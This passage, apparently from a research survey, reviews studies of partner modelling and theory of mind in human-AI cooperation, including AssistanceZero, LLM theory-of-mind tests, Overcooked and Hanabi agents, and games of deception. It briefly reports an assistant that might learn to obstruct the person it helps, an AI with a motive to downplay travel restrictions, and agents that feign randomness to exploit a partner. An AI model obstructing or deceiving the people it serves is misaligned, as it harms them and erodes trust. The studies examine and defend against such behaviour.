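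So a robot that doesn't realize a person is teaching it does at least as well as one that assumes a person is teaching when they aren't. The proof allows for imperfect teaching, as long as the person does no worse than if they had not tried to teach.

Milli and Dragan then tested this on routes that 60 people had taken through a small grid with coloured tiles, each colour either safe or dangerous. As the theory predicted, robots that expected teaching did worst with people who were not teaching. The theory also predicted that the robot that expected teaching would do best with participants who knew that a learner would see their route, but the literal-minded robot did slightly better, a difference that was not significant.

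One reason is that some people who are told to teach don't do it. The literal model described 30% of them better than the pedagogic model did. In simulations with that mixture, the robot that expected teaching dropped to 90% accuracy, while the literal robot was hardly affected. The first robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so this explains only part of the result. Milli and Dragan think that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified.

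Milli and Dragan show that a model can become better at predicting what people do and worse at working out what they want. For example, suppose only people who want Italian food order pizza, only people who want Thai food order curry, and both groups sometimes order salad. A model that improves its forecast of how often people order pizza will predict better overall. But anyone who sees a pizza order already knows the person wants Italian food, so the improvement doesn't help. Working out what someone who orders salad wants depends on how often each group orders it, and the model may have become worse at predicting that.

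An assistant that treats everything Ben does as a message could make the same mistake. If he orders Italian food three times, it might conclude that he is telling it never to suggest anything else.

### Helping to build a house

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in very small settings, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) introduced one with more than 10^400 possible goals. It uses a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person starts building a house from a plan, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain 1 point for every correct action and lose 1 for every incorrect one.

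If the assistant can't ask, placing a block is worthwhile only when it is more than 50% sure the block is right. At first it is almost never that sure. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, therefore learned to build little or nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and the training, it contributed only about 7% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, based on the game so far. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and picks a promising one. The network is only a first-order partner model, because it represents the person's goal and next action but not what the person thinks the assistant knows.

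To train it, the researchers needed a simulated person. Simulations that pursued the goal as efficiently as possible built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Simulations that imitated recordings of five people predicted well but built too slowly, because small errors added up. Combining imitation with planning worked best. The table shows how different assistants did with this simulated person on houses they had not seen in training.

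| | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 245 | none |
| Predicts the person's actions and carries them out when confident | 240 | 2% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for an actual expert. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the intended height and removed the others itself.

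The comparison probably overstates AssistanceZero's advantage. Its main rival learned to help from recordings of only nine sessions with a human expert, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated person as often as necessary. The researchers also did not compare it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, because that method was hard to apply to the building game. Guessing and waiting for a correction is a good strategy in the game because a wrong block is easy to remove, but it would be a poor strategy for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a letter of resignation.

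Laidlaw and colleagues would like to train chatbots in a similar way. The user's task would be hidden from the chatbot, and another model would judge at the end of the conversation whether the chatbot had completed it. They argue that current training rewards single replies that people rate highly, which discourages a chatbot from asking what the user means. If the reward depended on the whole conversation, the chatbot would earn more of it by asking a question that led to a better result.

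When the researchers tried to help PPO by rewarding the assistant only for its own correct actions, they noted that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Understanding an incomplete instruction

In the building game, people showed the assistant what they wanted without telling it. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested whether language models can combine what a person says with what the person does. A simulated person walks through a maze of locked doors towards a gem and can be heard making a request to a helper. In one case, the person stops at a red door and says, "Give me a red key for this door?" Two red doors stand between the person and the gem, so a helper who brings one key follows the instruction but doesn't get the person to the gem.

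The researchers wrote 20 such scenarios. Eight instructions were clear, six left out necessary information, and six had more than one possible meaning. They tested three language models with two prompts. One contained two explained scenarios, and the other had seven worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and extra rules, including one to infer which gem the person wants. Fifty-two students did the same task with roughly the information in the first prompt. The table shows how often the models and students correctly identified the person's goal.

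| | Two explained scenarios | Seven worked examples and extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | not tested |

Saad and colleagues conclude that the two larger models can match people, but the models did so only with help that the people didn't get. With similar information, people did much better than GPT-4o, and their lead over DeepSeek-R1 just missed statistical significance. There were only 20 scenarios, so the difference between 80% and 85% is a single scenario. All three models are now well behind the best ones, so the low scores are poor evidence of what current assistants can do.

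When asked "Can you unlock this red door?", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with the shorter prompt often treated unlocking that door as the whole task, although a blue door also stood between the person and the gem. Human participants sometimes missed the purpose of a request too. In the scenario they found hardest, the person walked towards a blue key and said, "Can you go get the red key?" There were two red keys, one of them behind a locked blue door. The helper was supposed to fetch the other red key while the person picked up the blue one, but only 56% of participants identified the person's goal.

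The models also had to say whether each instruction was clear. With the shorter prompt, GPT-4o labelled all 20 unclear, including the eight clear ones. With the longer prompt, it still mislabelled five of the eight. An assistant that asked a question whenever an instruction seemed unclear would have asked about nearly all of them, even though GPT-4o with the longer prompt could usually work out the goal without asking. At 85% accuracy, and with a penalty of 0.2 per question, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for a mistake is more than about a third of the value of a success, and fetching the wrong key from the next room may well be a smaller loss than that.

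## Whether modelling the partner improves cooperation with people

To find out whether partner models improve cooperation, we have to look at how the cooperation turns out, because being able to say what a person wants is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping them. A helper that fetches the right key has cooperated well, even if it could not have said what the person wanted. An assistant might correctly say that Ben would rather eat Italian food but still book the Thai restaurant.

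### Knowing what a partner will do

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour well to them. We rarely need this distinction for people, because someone who expects their opponent to play rock in rock–paper–scissors will play paper.

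Language models don't always do this. Riemer and colleagues had several of them play 100 rounds against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against constant rock, a player who always chooses paper earns 1 point per round, while a player who chooses all three moves equally often averages 0. The researchers measured functional theory of mind by *regret*, the number of points a player misses by not responding in the best way:

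regret = sum over all rounds of (best possible reward − actual reward)

| | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move and still did about as badly as someone choosing at random.

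DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, showed the opposite pattern and played better than it would have by acting on its own predictions. This didn't hold for every partner. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a tit-for-tat player, it predicted 88.9% of its partner's moves correctly but had a regret of 4.8 points per round, compared with 0.9 if it had acted on those predictions.

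Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 per round when the prompt included its opponent's next move. That was three times the regret of the simple program, which had to learn the opponent's habits from scratch. These are old models, and GPT-5.4 acted almost perfectly on beliefs it was told in the hide-and-seek study, so newer models probably have less trouble acting on what they are told. Researchers still discuss the inconsistency, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "knowing-doing gap".

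Story questions can fail to reveal this gap. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on which GPT-4 correctly answered about 90% of questions about characters' mental states, but only about 50% of those about what the characters would do and about 15% of those that asked it to judge what they did.

The simple program in the table counts moves and has no concept of a mind, yet it adapted better than most of the language models. Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition. They note that learning methods with and without an explicit model of the partner can, in principle, produce the same behaviour. So whether a partner model helps depends on what is easier to learn in practice, which only experiments can show.

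### Better test scores

If better theory of mind makes a better assistant, methods that raise a model's scores on theory-of-mind tests should also make it more useful. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested this with four existing methods. Two only change the prompt. "Foresee and Reflect" has the model think about how the situation may develop before it answers, and "Perspective Taking" has it consider only what the other person has perceived. The other two train the model further on theory-of-mind stories, one by having it imitate correct answers and the other by rewarding it for answering correctly.

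The methods were designed for stories about other people, so Gong and colleagues adapted them to conversation. For instance, they replaced the main character's name in the training stories with "I". They applied all four methods to Llama 3.1 8B and all except reward training to GPT-4o. The resulting variants scored higher than the original models on existing theory-of-mind tests.

The variants then talked to simulated users. Some tasks had a measurable goal: answering questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, writing code, or editing a document. In others, the user wanted emotional support. The table compares each original model with its best variant on each measure. This somewhat overstates the methods' benefit, because nobody could have known in advance which variant would do best.

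| | GPT-4o | Its best variant | Llama 3.1 8B | Its best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, physics and moral questions (% correct) | 83.2 | 83.4 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| Mental health counselling (score) | 7.37 | 7.58 | 7.37 | 7.49 |
| Emotional support (score) | 7.36 | 7.54 | 7.45 | 7.53 |
| Average rank given by people (lower is better) | 2.53 | 2.43 | 3.09 | 2.88 |

No method significantly improved performance on any of the goal-directed tasks. In emotional support, the prompting methods produced small but significant gains, mainly because the models listened better and showed more empathy. Reward training on the stories lowered Llama's score for ethical conduct in the emotional support conversations from 5.92 to 5.52.

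These variants did not improve on coding and editing, where the user's first message leaves out some of the requirements and an assistant that was better at working out what people want should have done better. The lack of progress in maths might be because the model already knows that the user wants the right answer, which leaves a partner model little to add, but this doesn't explain the coding and editing results.

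For the last row of the table, 100 people each chose a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis, and had a three-round conversation about it. In each round they ranked anonymous replies from the original model and its variants. Gong and colleagues measured how much people's rankings agreed on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.015 for the GPT-4o variants and 0.004 for the Llama variants.

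Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements were too subtle for people to notice. They also mention that people may have noticed the differences but disagreed about whether they were improvements. For example, someone in a job crisis may want sympathy or may want a list of next steps. The data don't show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same numbers.

The study covers two models that were already old when it appeared, and it used only simulated users for the goal-directed tasks. Its result is also narrower than its title suggests. It shows that practice on story questions transfers poorly to conversation, but a model might still benefit from practice at predicting the person it is talking to.

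### Predicting the user's reply

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant to predict what the user will say about a draft and fix whatever it expects them to complain about before showing it to them. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to write an invitation to Ben's birthday dinner. It drafts one, predicts that she will reply "You forgot to say where it is", and adds the address before she sees the draft.

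Each turn goes as follows:

1. The assistant writes a short plan, then chooses whether to ask a question, write a draft, or submit the last draft it showed.
2. If it chooses to draft, it writes one that the user can't see yet.
3. It writes the reply it expects from the user.
4. A fixed set of rules looks for signs of dissatisfaction in that reply, such as a question mark or the word "wrong". If it finds any, the assistant writes a new draft and predicts again. It can revise up to three times.
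5. The assistant shows its latest draft, and the user answers.

The rules in step 4 never check the draft itself, so the assistant revises only if it predicts a complaint. The training therefore has to teach it to predict complaints accurately.

The user's real reply shows what the assistant should have predicted, but only for the draft the user sees. To get replies to the discarded drafts, Zeng and colleagues used another language model as the user and asked it, after the conversation, how it would have replied to each of them. A real person would be unlikely to tolerate being questioned about every discarded draft.

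The training combines two signals. One adjusts the assistant so that the user's actual replies become more probable under its predictions. The other rewards good conversations. The assistant attempts each task four times, and each attempt earns

reward = task score − 0.01 × the user's effort

where effort depends on the number of turns and the length of the messages. The training then strengthens the behaviour in attempts that earned more than the average of the four and weakens it in the rest. This second part is a standard method called GRPO. Zeng and colleagues capped the influence of the prediction signal at half that of the reward, because it gives feedback on every word and could otherwise have dominated.

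The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table shows the percentage of maths problems solved, the percentage of tests that its programs passed, and how closely its documents matched the wording of a reference article.

| | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| GRPO only | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Draft-and-revise loop with GRPO, no prediction training | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
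| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The headline rise in maths, from 74.1% to 79.6%, combines the effects of the loop and of learning to predict the user, because the assistant that scored 74.1% had neither. The loop alone accounts for 3.7 of the 5.5 points. Prediction training adds only 1.8, which is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

Taken together, the comparisons are more convincing evidence for prediction training than any one of them. Zeng and colleagues also trained versions without the penalty for effort, and there prediction training added 5.0 points in maths, 6.3 in coding and 1.1 in writing. It raised the score in all six comparisons, with or without the penalty. These aren't six independent tests, though, because they reuse the same tasks and each version comes from a single training run.

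Prediction training also reduced how often the simulated user had to reply, by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, and the results were better. In maths, the number of replies hardly changed.

An assistant could also avoid mistakes by asking more questions. The trained assistant never asked any in maths and rarely did in coding, but questions made up a third of its actions in writing, where the first message leaves most of the document open. When Zeng and colleagues added a bonus that kept its choice of actions more varied, questions rose to 22% of its actions in maths, and its score fell from 79.6 to 72.6. Scores also fell in coding and writing, but by less. This fits the earlier calculation about when to ask, because asking about a fully stated problem has a downside and no benefit. However, the bonus rewarded variety rather than good questions, so the experiment doesn't show that useful questions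 would also have lowered the scores.

### Simulated users and real ones

Zeng and colleagues trained and tested the assistant with the same simulated user, so it may have learned that particular model's habits. It did learn more than the simulated user's phrasing: when another language model judged whether the predictions had anticipated the content of the replies, prediction training raised the score in coding from 30 to 47 out of 100. But people may complain about different things, or lose patience and say nothing. The researchers call a study with human users the most important next step.

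Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, ran the same scenarios in 2,000 simulated conversations and with 290 people. In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality had the most influence on what happened. With real people, the AI's characteristics mattered more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. A researcher who had run only the simulations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what to design for.

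Cohen and colleagues varied, among other characteristics, how much the AI's instructions told it to consider the user's beliefs and intentions. In a scenario where the AI had a motive to play down travel restrictions, people gave moderately lower ratings for the AI's truthfulness and for how well they had achieved their own goals when the AI was told to consider their beliefs and intentions more. This evidence is weak because each version of a scenario had only about a dozen participants and the method doesn't test for statistical significance.

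Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test with people in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, switching an agent's partner model on and off. Sixty-eight people made burgers with the agent, which was based on GPT-4o mini, in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which players share a cramped kitchen and have to fill orders before time runs out. With the partner model on, the agent regularly wrote itself a short description of the person's habits, such as dealing with the most urgent orders first, and adjusted its plans to fit.

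Giving the agent a partner model made no significant difference to the team's score. Among people who couldn't exchange messages with the agent, the average best score was 181 with the partner model and 177 without it. But people agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel the agent understands me" when the agent used the partner model, although nobody had told them which version they were playing with.

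Before the experiment, Zhang and colleagues had tested the agent with a rule-based computer partner. It averaged 136 points over ten games with the partner model and 115.5 over ten games without it. They call this a significant improvement, but the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, based on the standard deviations they report. If the partner model did help more with the rule-based partner than with people, one explanation is that people adapt to the agent. A person who sees the agent heading for the lettuce will cook the beef instead, which makes up for much of what the agent fails to infer.

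In this experiment, the partner model itself did no significant harm. Scores were lowest when the person and the agent could both send messages, probably because reading and clicking took attention away from cooking. Yin and colleagues therefore go beyond the evidence when they cite the experiment to suggest that pretending an AI has a theory of mind could hinder collaboration. Their main proposal, that researchers should study how people and machines adapt to each other instead of testing machines alone, fits the results better.

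### Practising with many partners

The Overcooked agents of a few years earlier had no component for modelling their partners. Most of them learned by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Agents trained this way work very well with their copies but poorly with other partners. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), which introduced Overcooked as a test, found that they did drastically worse when paired with a simulated human.

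Two cooks who meet in a narrow passage can get past each other if both keep left or both keep right. An agent trained only with copies of itself may always keep left, so it has never needed to learn what to do when a partner keeps right.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a remedy called *Fictitious Co-Play*. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that some would settle on the left and others on the right. They saved each agent at the start, middle and end of its training, which gave them 96 partners, from beginners to experts. Then they trained one new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

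In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with the Fictitious Co-Play agent and several others. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than any other teams, and people preferred it as a partner. One participant said that some partners seemed to know they had to move around people, while others got stuck. Leaving the early and middle versions out of training reduced deliveries with a simulated human from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

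The agent trained with varied practice beat other agents, including one trained with a model of human players. That model learned from half of only five recorded games in each kitchen, and a better model might have done better, so the result is not strong evidence that a partner model is unnecessary. It mainly shows that varied practice works better than a model built from very little data.

Strouse and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents don't learn to infer what people prefer. All 96 training partners wanted as much soup as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Partners trained to score well all make onion soup, so an agent that has practised with them has never worked with anyone who wants tomato. When a person who dislikes onions starts a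 tomato soup, the agent ruins it. An assistant trained only with people who eat at the nearest restaurant would have a similar problem when Ben walks to one farther away.

The paper's solution is to include training partners with unusual tastes. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead varied the partners' conventions, training an agent with partners chosen to work badly with one another. People scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25.

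### Taking hints at face value

In Overcooked, both players can see the whole kitchen, but in the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They have to play cards of five colours in the right order, for a maximum score of 25, and can help each other only with a limited number of hints, such as "this card is green". *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes how agents trained by self-play turn such hints into a private code, in which "blue" might mean "play your leftmost card". The code works very well between copies of the same agent but fails with unfamiliar partners.

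Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, found a way to train agents without such codes. Their agent interprets everything its partners have done so far as if they had acted at random. By Bayes' rule,

P(my cards | hint) ∝ P(partner gives this hint | my cards) × P(my cards)

If the partner chooses hints at random, the first factor is the same whatever cards the agent holds, so the choice of hint carries no information. With no planning to infer from, the agent learns only the fact that the hint reveals, such as that a card is green.

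An agent that expected its partners to go on acting at random would have no reason to give them hints. Off-belief learning avoids this problem by assuming random play only in the past. The agent expects everyone to play as sensibly as it does from now on, so a useful fact is worth sharing. Level-k reasoning uses one assumption for both the partner's past and future actions. Hu and colleagues also proved that off-belief learning has only one solution for a given starting point, so in principle two agents trained separately end up playing the same way and can cooperate at once.

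These agents averaged 20.92 points out of 25 without inferring anything from each other's choices, so most of the possible score in Hanabi requires no such inference. The method can add these inferences one level at a time. A level-2 agent interprets its partners' past actions as those of level-1 agents. If a partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows something the agent doesn't. Hu and colleagues tested the agents with a bot trained to imitate human players. Level-1 agents cooperated with the bot better than earlier methods did, and agents at level 2 and above did better still.

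Their partners were all programs, though. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) had earlier tried a related method with human players who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. It called the results encouraging but warned that they don't show the method will work with people in every game.

### Whether practice builds a hidden partner model

Fictitious Co-Play gives an agent no separate component for modelling its partner, but the agent may still learn to do so. Its network has a memory, and it has to treat a beginner differently from an expert. If it uses its memory of how the current partner has played to predict their next move, it has a partner model in the broad sense.

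An agent can play well with people without modelling them. An agent that steps aside whenever someone blocks its path will look considerate even if it remembers nothing about them. One could test whether an agent models its partner by removing the agent's memory and measuring how much worse it plays. Strouse and colleagues varied the memory of the training partners instead, which doesn't show whether the agent itself models its partner.

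An agent's stated predictions aren't a reliable test either. DeepSeek-R1 predicted its opponent badly but still beat it. It may have used more information about the opponent than its answers showed, or it may just have kept playing paper because paper kept winning. Similarly, in Zeng and colleagues' coding experiments, the version trained on rewards without prediction training passed far more tests than the untrained model, but its predictions of the user's replies got no closer to the real ones. The overlap in wording was 13.8% before training and 12.8% after it, compared with 43.8% with prediction training. Rewards for good collaboration can evidently improve an assistant without improving its stated predictions of how the user will react.

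The tomato soup test is more informative because the agent must help with a want it has not encountered before. An assistant that has inferred Ben's taste for Italian food can use that knowledge in new situations, because it represents what he wants separately from how he gets it. The Fictitious Co-Play agent could not do this with whatever it had learned about its partners.

An explicit model can also fail this way. If its list of possible wants doesn't include tomato soup, it will never infer that someone wants tomato soup, whatever the evidence. With either approach, someone has to anticipate the want, but adding it to a model is usually easier than training another set of partners. This advantage grows with the number of things people might want. AssistanceZero, which explicitly predicts the person's goal, could help people build far more different houses than anyone could train partners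 for.

### When the person models the machine

People also have to work out what the machine knows. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied whether people who are better at this get more out of AI. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. Gong and colleagues had used the same set of questions with simulated users.

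People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right. Working with GPT-4o raised this by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16, although Llama alone got only 39% right. People improved even on questions that the model couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. In a second dataset, people received written advice from an AI but couldn't discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. Being able to discuss the advice seems to protect people when it is wrong, though the two datasets also differ in their tasks and AI systems.

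Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with AI. The correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34, so the best solo problem-solvers were not always the best collaborators. To find out what makes a good collaborator, the researchers had language models rate each person's messages for signs of theory of mind, such as adapting a request to what the AI knows and can do. A message like "You can't see our calendar, but Ben is away until six" would score well.

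People with higher ratings did better with AI, and the ratings did not reliably predict how well they did alone. The difference between the two settings is not clear-cut, because the estimated effect when working alone was also positive (0.40, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.99), and the interval for the additional effect when working with AI barely excludes zero (0.65, from 0.02 to 1.26). The ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that is unrelated to solo ability, so they explain only about 5% of the variation in it.

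The study found no measurable benefit from AI for someone whose messages show no theory of mind, but that estimate is very uncertain. For a person who gets 55% right alone, it is compatible with getting about 35% to 71% right with AI.

Gong and colleagues found no benefit from better theory of mind on the same questions, which may be because they tried to improve the model's understanding of the user, while Riedl and Weidmann measured the user's understanding of the model. An exam question makes clear what the user wants. It is much less clear what the model has misunderstood or which of its claims to check, and only the user can work that out.

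All of this is correlational. The ratings come from the same messages that the AI answered, and a clear message will get a better answer whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knows. To reduce this problem, Riedl and Weidmann rated each person's general tendency to take the AI's perspective from their messages about other questions, and controlled for spelling and the length of the conversation. They also found that when someone's messages showed more perspective-taking than usual for that person, the AI's answers were better than usual too, so a lasting difference between people, such as experience with chatbots, can't be the whole explanation.

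None of these steps shows what caused the better answers, as Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge. To find out, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group of users to consider what the AI knows and compare their results with those of other users. Without that experiment, we can't tell whether Ana's remark about the calendar helped because she thought about what the assistant could see or just because she likes to explain things.

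## How partner models can serve manipulation and mistrust

An agent can know what someone wants without caring about it, just as it can know a norm without following it. An assistant that knows how much Ben likes Italian food can use this to book him a good dinner, or to tell the restaurant that he would pay extra. It uses the same partner model in both cases, but with a different goal. In an assistance game, the machine shares the person's reward, so it uses whatever it learns about Ben to help him. If the Bayesian Reciprocator gave other players' payoffs no weight, it could predict those players just as well but would never give them anything.

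### Choosing in order to be misread

People who know that someone is drawing conclusions from their choices may choose differently. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated this with a buyer and a seller:

1. The buyer walks to one of two fruits, an apple or an orange, and eats it.
2. The seller, who knows the distances but not the buyer's tastes, sees the choice and sets a price for each fruit.
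3. The buyer buys one of the fruits at that price.

The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, and so do their distances and their prices. Suppose Ben values the orange at 9 and the apple at 1, and the orange is 8 steps away and the apple 2. If he ignores the seller, he walks to the orange, which nets him 9 − 8 = 1, while the apple would net him 1 − 2 = −1. Only a buyer who values the orange above 8 would do this, so the seller charges 8 for it.

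If Ben anticipates this, he can eat the apple first. The seller then concludes only that he values the apple above 2, and its best price for the orange drops to 4.5.

| | First fruit is worth | Price of the orange | Ben's total | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben ignores the seller** | 1 | 8 | 1 + (9 − 8) = 2 | 8 |
| **Ben misleads the seller** | −1 | 4.5 | −1 + (9 − 4.5) = 3.5 | 4.5 |

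Ben gains 1.5 and the seller loses 3.5. The missing 2 is what Ben gave up by eating the wrong fruit. (These prices assume that the seller starts with no idea of his taste and expects him always to pick the better option. The simulated buyers sometimes slipped, but the pattern was the same.)

A more sophisticated seller expects the trick. With these distances, starting with the apple benefits every buyer who values the orange below 9.75, so the seller learns almost nothing from the choice and does best to charge about 5 for each fruit. Ben still gets his orange cheaply. Scepticism keeps the seller from drawing a false conclusion, but it can't recover the information an honest choice would have given. In the simulations, the sceptical seller ignored the buyer's choice when one fruit was very close, but trusted a buyer who walked to the farther one. A buyer who reasoned even more deeply could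 do little to deceive this seller.

The person in the paperclip example also chose a slightly worse action because a machine was watching. That person wanted to be understood, since the machine shared their reward, whereas Ben wants the seller to misread him because a lower price helps him and hurts the seller. The reasoning is much the same in both cases, so Alon and colleagues attribute the deception to the combination of theory of mind and conflicting interests. If restaurants started setting Ben's prices by where he walks, an assistant would soon learn much less about his taste from his walks.

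### Why a shallow player can't recognise a deeper one

The sceptical seller could protect itself because it reasoned one step further than the buyer. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) studies a player without that advantage. In each of twelve rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

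The receiver expects one of three kinds of sender. Two are bargainers, who start near zero and offer more when the receiver refuses. The third makes random offers. The receiver gains by refusing a bargainer's low offers but only loses money by refusing a random sender, so it should accept whatever a random sender offers.

A sender who can simulate this receiver pretends to be random. It opens with a more generous offer than a bargainer would make, and once the receiver concludes that the sender is random, the sender offers much less. The receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as any other. In the simulations, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

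More evidence doesn't help the receiver, because Bayes' rule only compares the explanations on the receiver's list with one another and doesn't test whether any of them is good. The true explanation can't be on the list, because a full model of the deeper sender would have to contain a full model of the receiver. This is the same self-reference that limits interactive POMDPs. The receiver therefore divides its belief among three wrong explanations and may become quite sure of one of them.

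### Seeing strategy in innocent behaviour

Reasoning more deeply than one's partner has its own dangers. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of waving to a friend in the street who doesn't wave back. The friend probably didn't see you, but you might think they saw you and ignored you, or even followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you. In each explanation, the friend is thinking about you more than in the one before.

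In the same bargaining game, one simulated receiver modelled senders deeply enough to allow for faked randomness. Because it had to rule out faking, it took five rounds on average to recognise a sender that really was random, compared with two for the simpler receiver.

The receiver did worse against an ordinary bargainer. It expected a strategic sender to open with a fairly generous offer, so when the bargainer opened low, the receiver concluded that the offers were random and accepted most of them. The bargainer would have offered more after a refusal, but the receiver rarely refused, so it never saw the evidence that would have corrected its mistake, and it earned little.

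This failure comes partly from assuming that a partner reasons exactly one step less deeply than oneself. Devaine and colleagues' k-ToM players consider every level below their own, so they could have recognised the bargainer. They would probably still be slow to stop suspecting a random sender. The simulations involved no patients, so they don't show that human paranoia works this way. Alon and colleagues offer excessive mentalizing as a possible mechanism, whereas paranoia is commonly thought to reflect a lack of theory of mind.

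Ideally, an agent would adjust how deeply it reasons about a partner to suit that partner and the situation. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon treats this as an open problem and doubts that people build a detailed model of everyone they meet.

### An alarm for behaviour that doesn't fit

A receiver that can't understand a deeper sender may still notice that something is wrong. The ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) adds an alarm to an interactive POMDP. After each round, the receiver does the following:

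1. It simulates how each kind of sender on its list would have behaved so far, and how much it would have earned from them.
2. It checks whether the actual offers form a typical pattern for that kind of sender. One way to do this is to compress the series of offers with an ordinary file-compression program. A long run of identical offers compresses much better than random offers do.
3. It checks whether its own earnings fall within the simulated range.
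4. It crosses off any kind of sender that fails either check, and never puts it back.
5. If the list is empty, it stops relying on its partner model and refuses every offer from then on.

The last step costs the receiver money too, but it works as a threat. A sender that reasons deeply enough to simulate the receiver can foresee the alarm and must make better offers to avoid triggering it. In zero-sum games, the receiver instead switches to the action with the least bad worst case.

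With one setting of the alarm, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%, though this ratio can fall even when both earn less. Against the less greedy of two deceptive senders, the best settings doubled the receiver's income from about 0.1 to 0.2 per round. Against the greedier one, the alarm usually ended the game so early that the receiver earned less than 0.1, and only the most lenient setting left the receiver better off. The senders also adapted by varying their offers just enough to keep looking random for a while.

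False alarms are a serious problem. A receiver who accepts everything from a truly random sender earns 0.5 per round on average, but even a lenient alarm reduced this to about 0.4. The probability of a false alarm during the game was just under one half with the most lenient setting and almost one with strict settings. Alon and colleagues themselves call the mechanism overly aggressive.

Such an alarm would do the most damage where deception is rare. Suppose one partner in ten is deceptive, and the alarm goes off for every deceptive partner and 40% of innocent ones. Out of 100 partners, the receiver would permanently stop dealing with 10 deceivers and 36 innocent partners, whereas the Bayesian Reciprocator can resume giving after a mistake. The alarm can even go off because a partner is more generous than expected.

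If Ben starts ordering salads, his behaviour no longer fits the assistant's model of him, but the most likely reason is that his tastes or plans have changed. The assistant should ask him about it. Alon and colleagues suggest moving in this direction by replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence. They also note that a warning may be enough when the players can talk.

### Reasoning models in economic games

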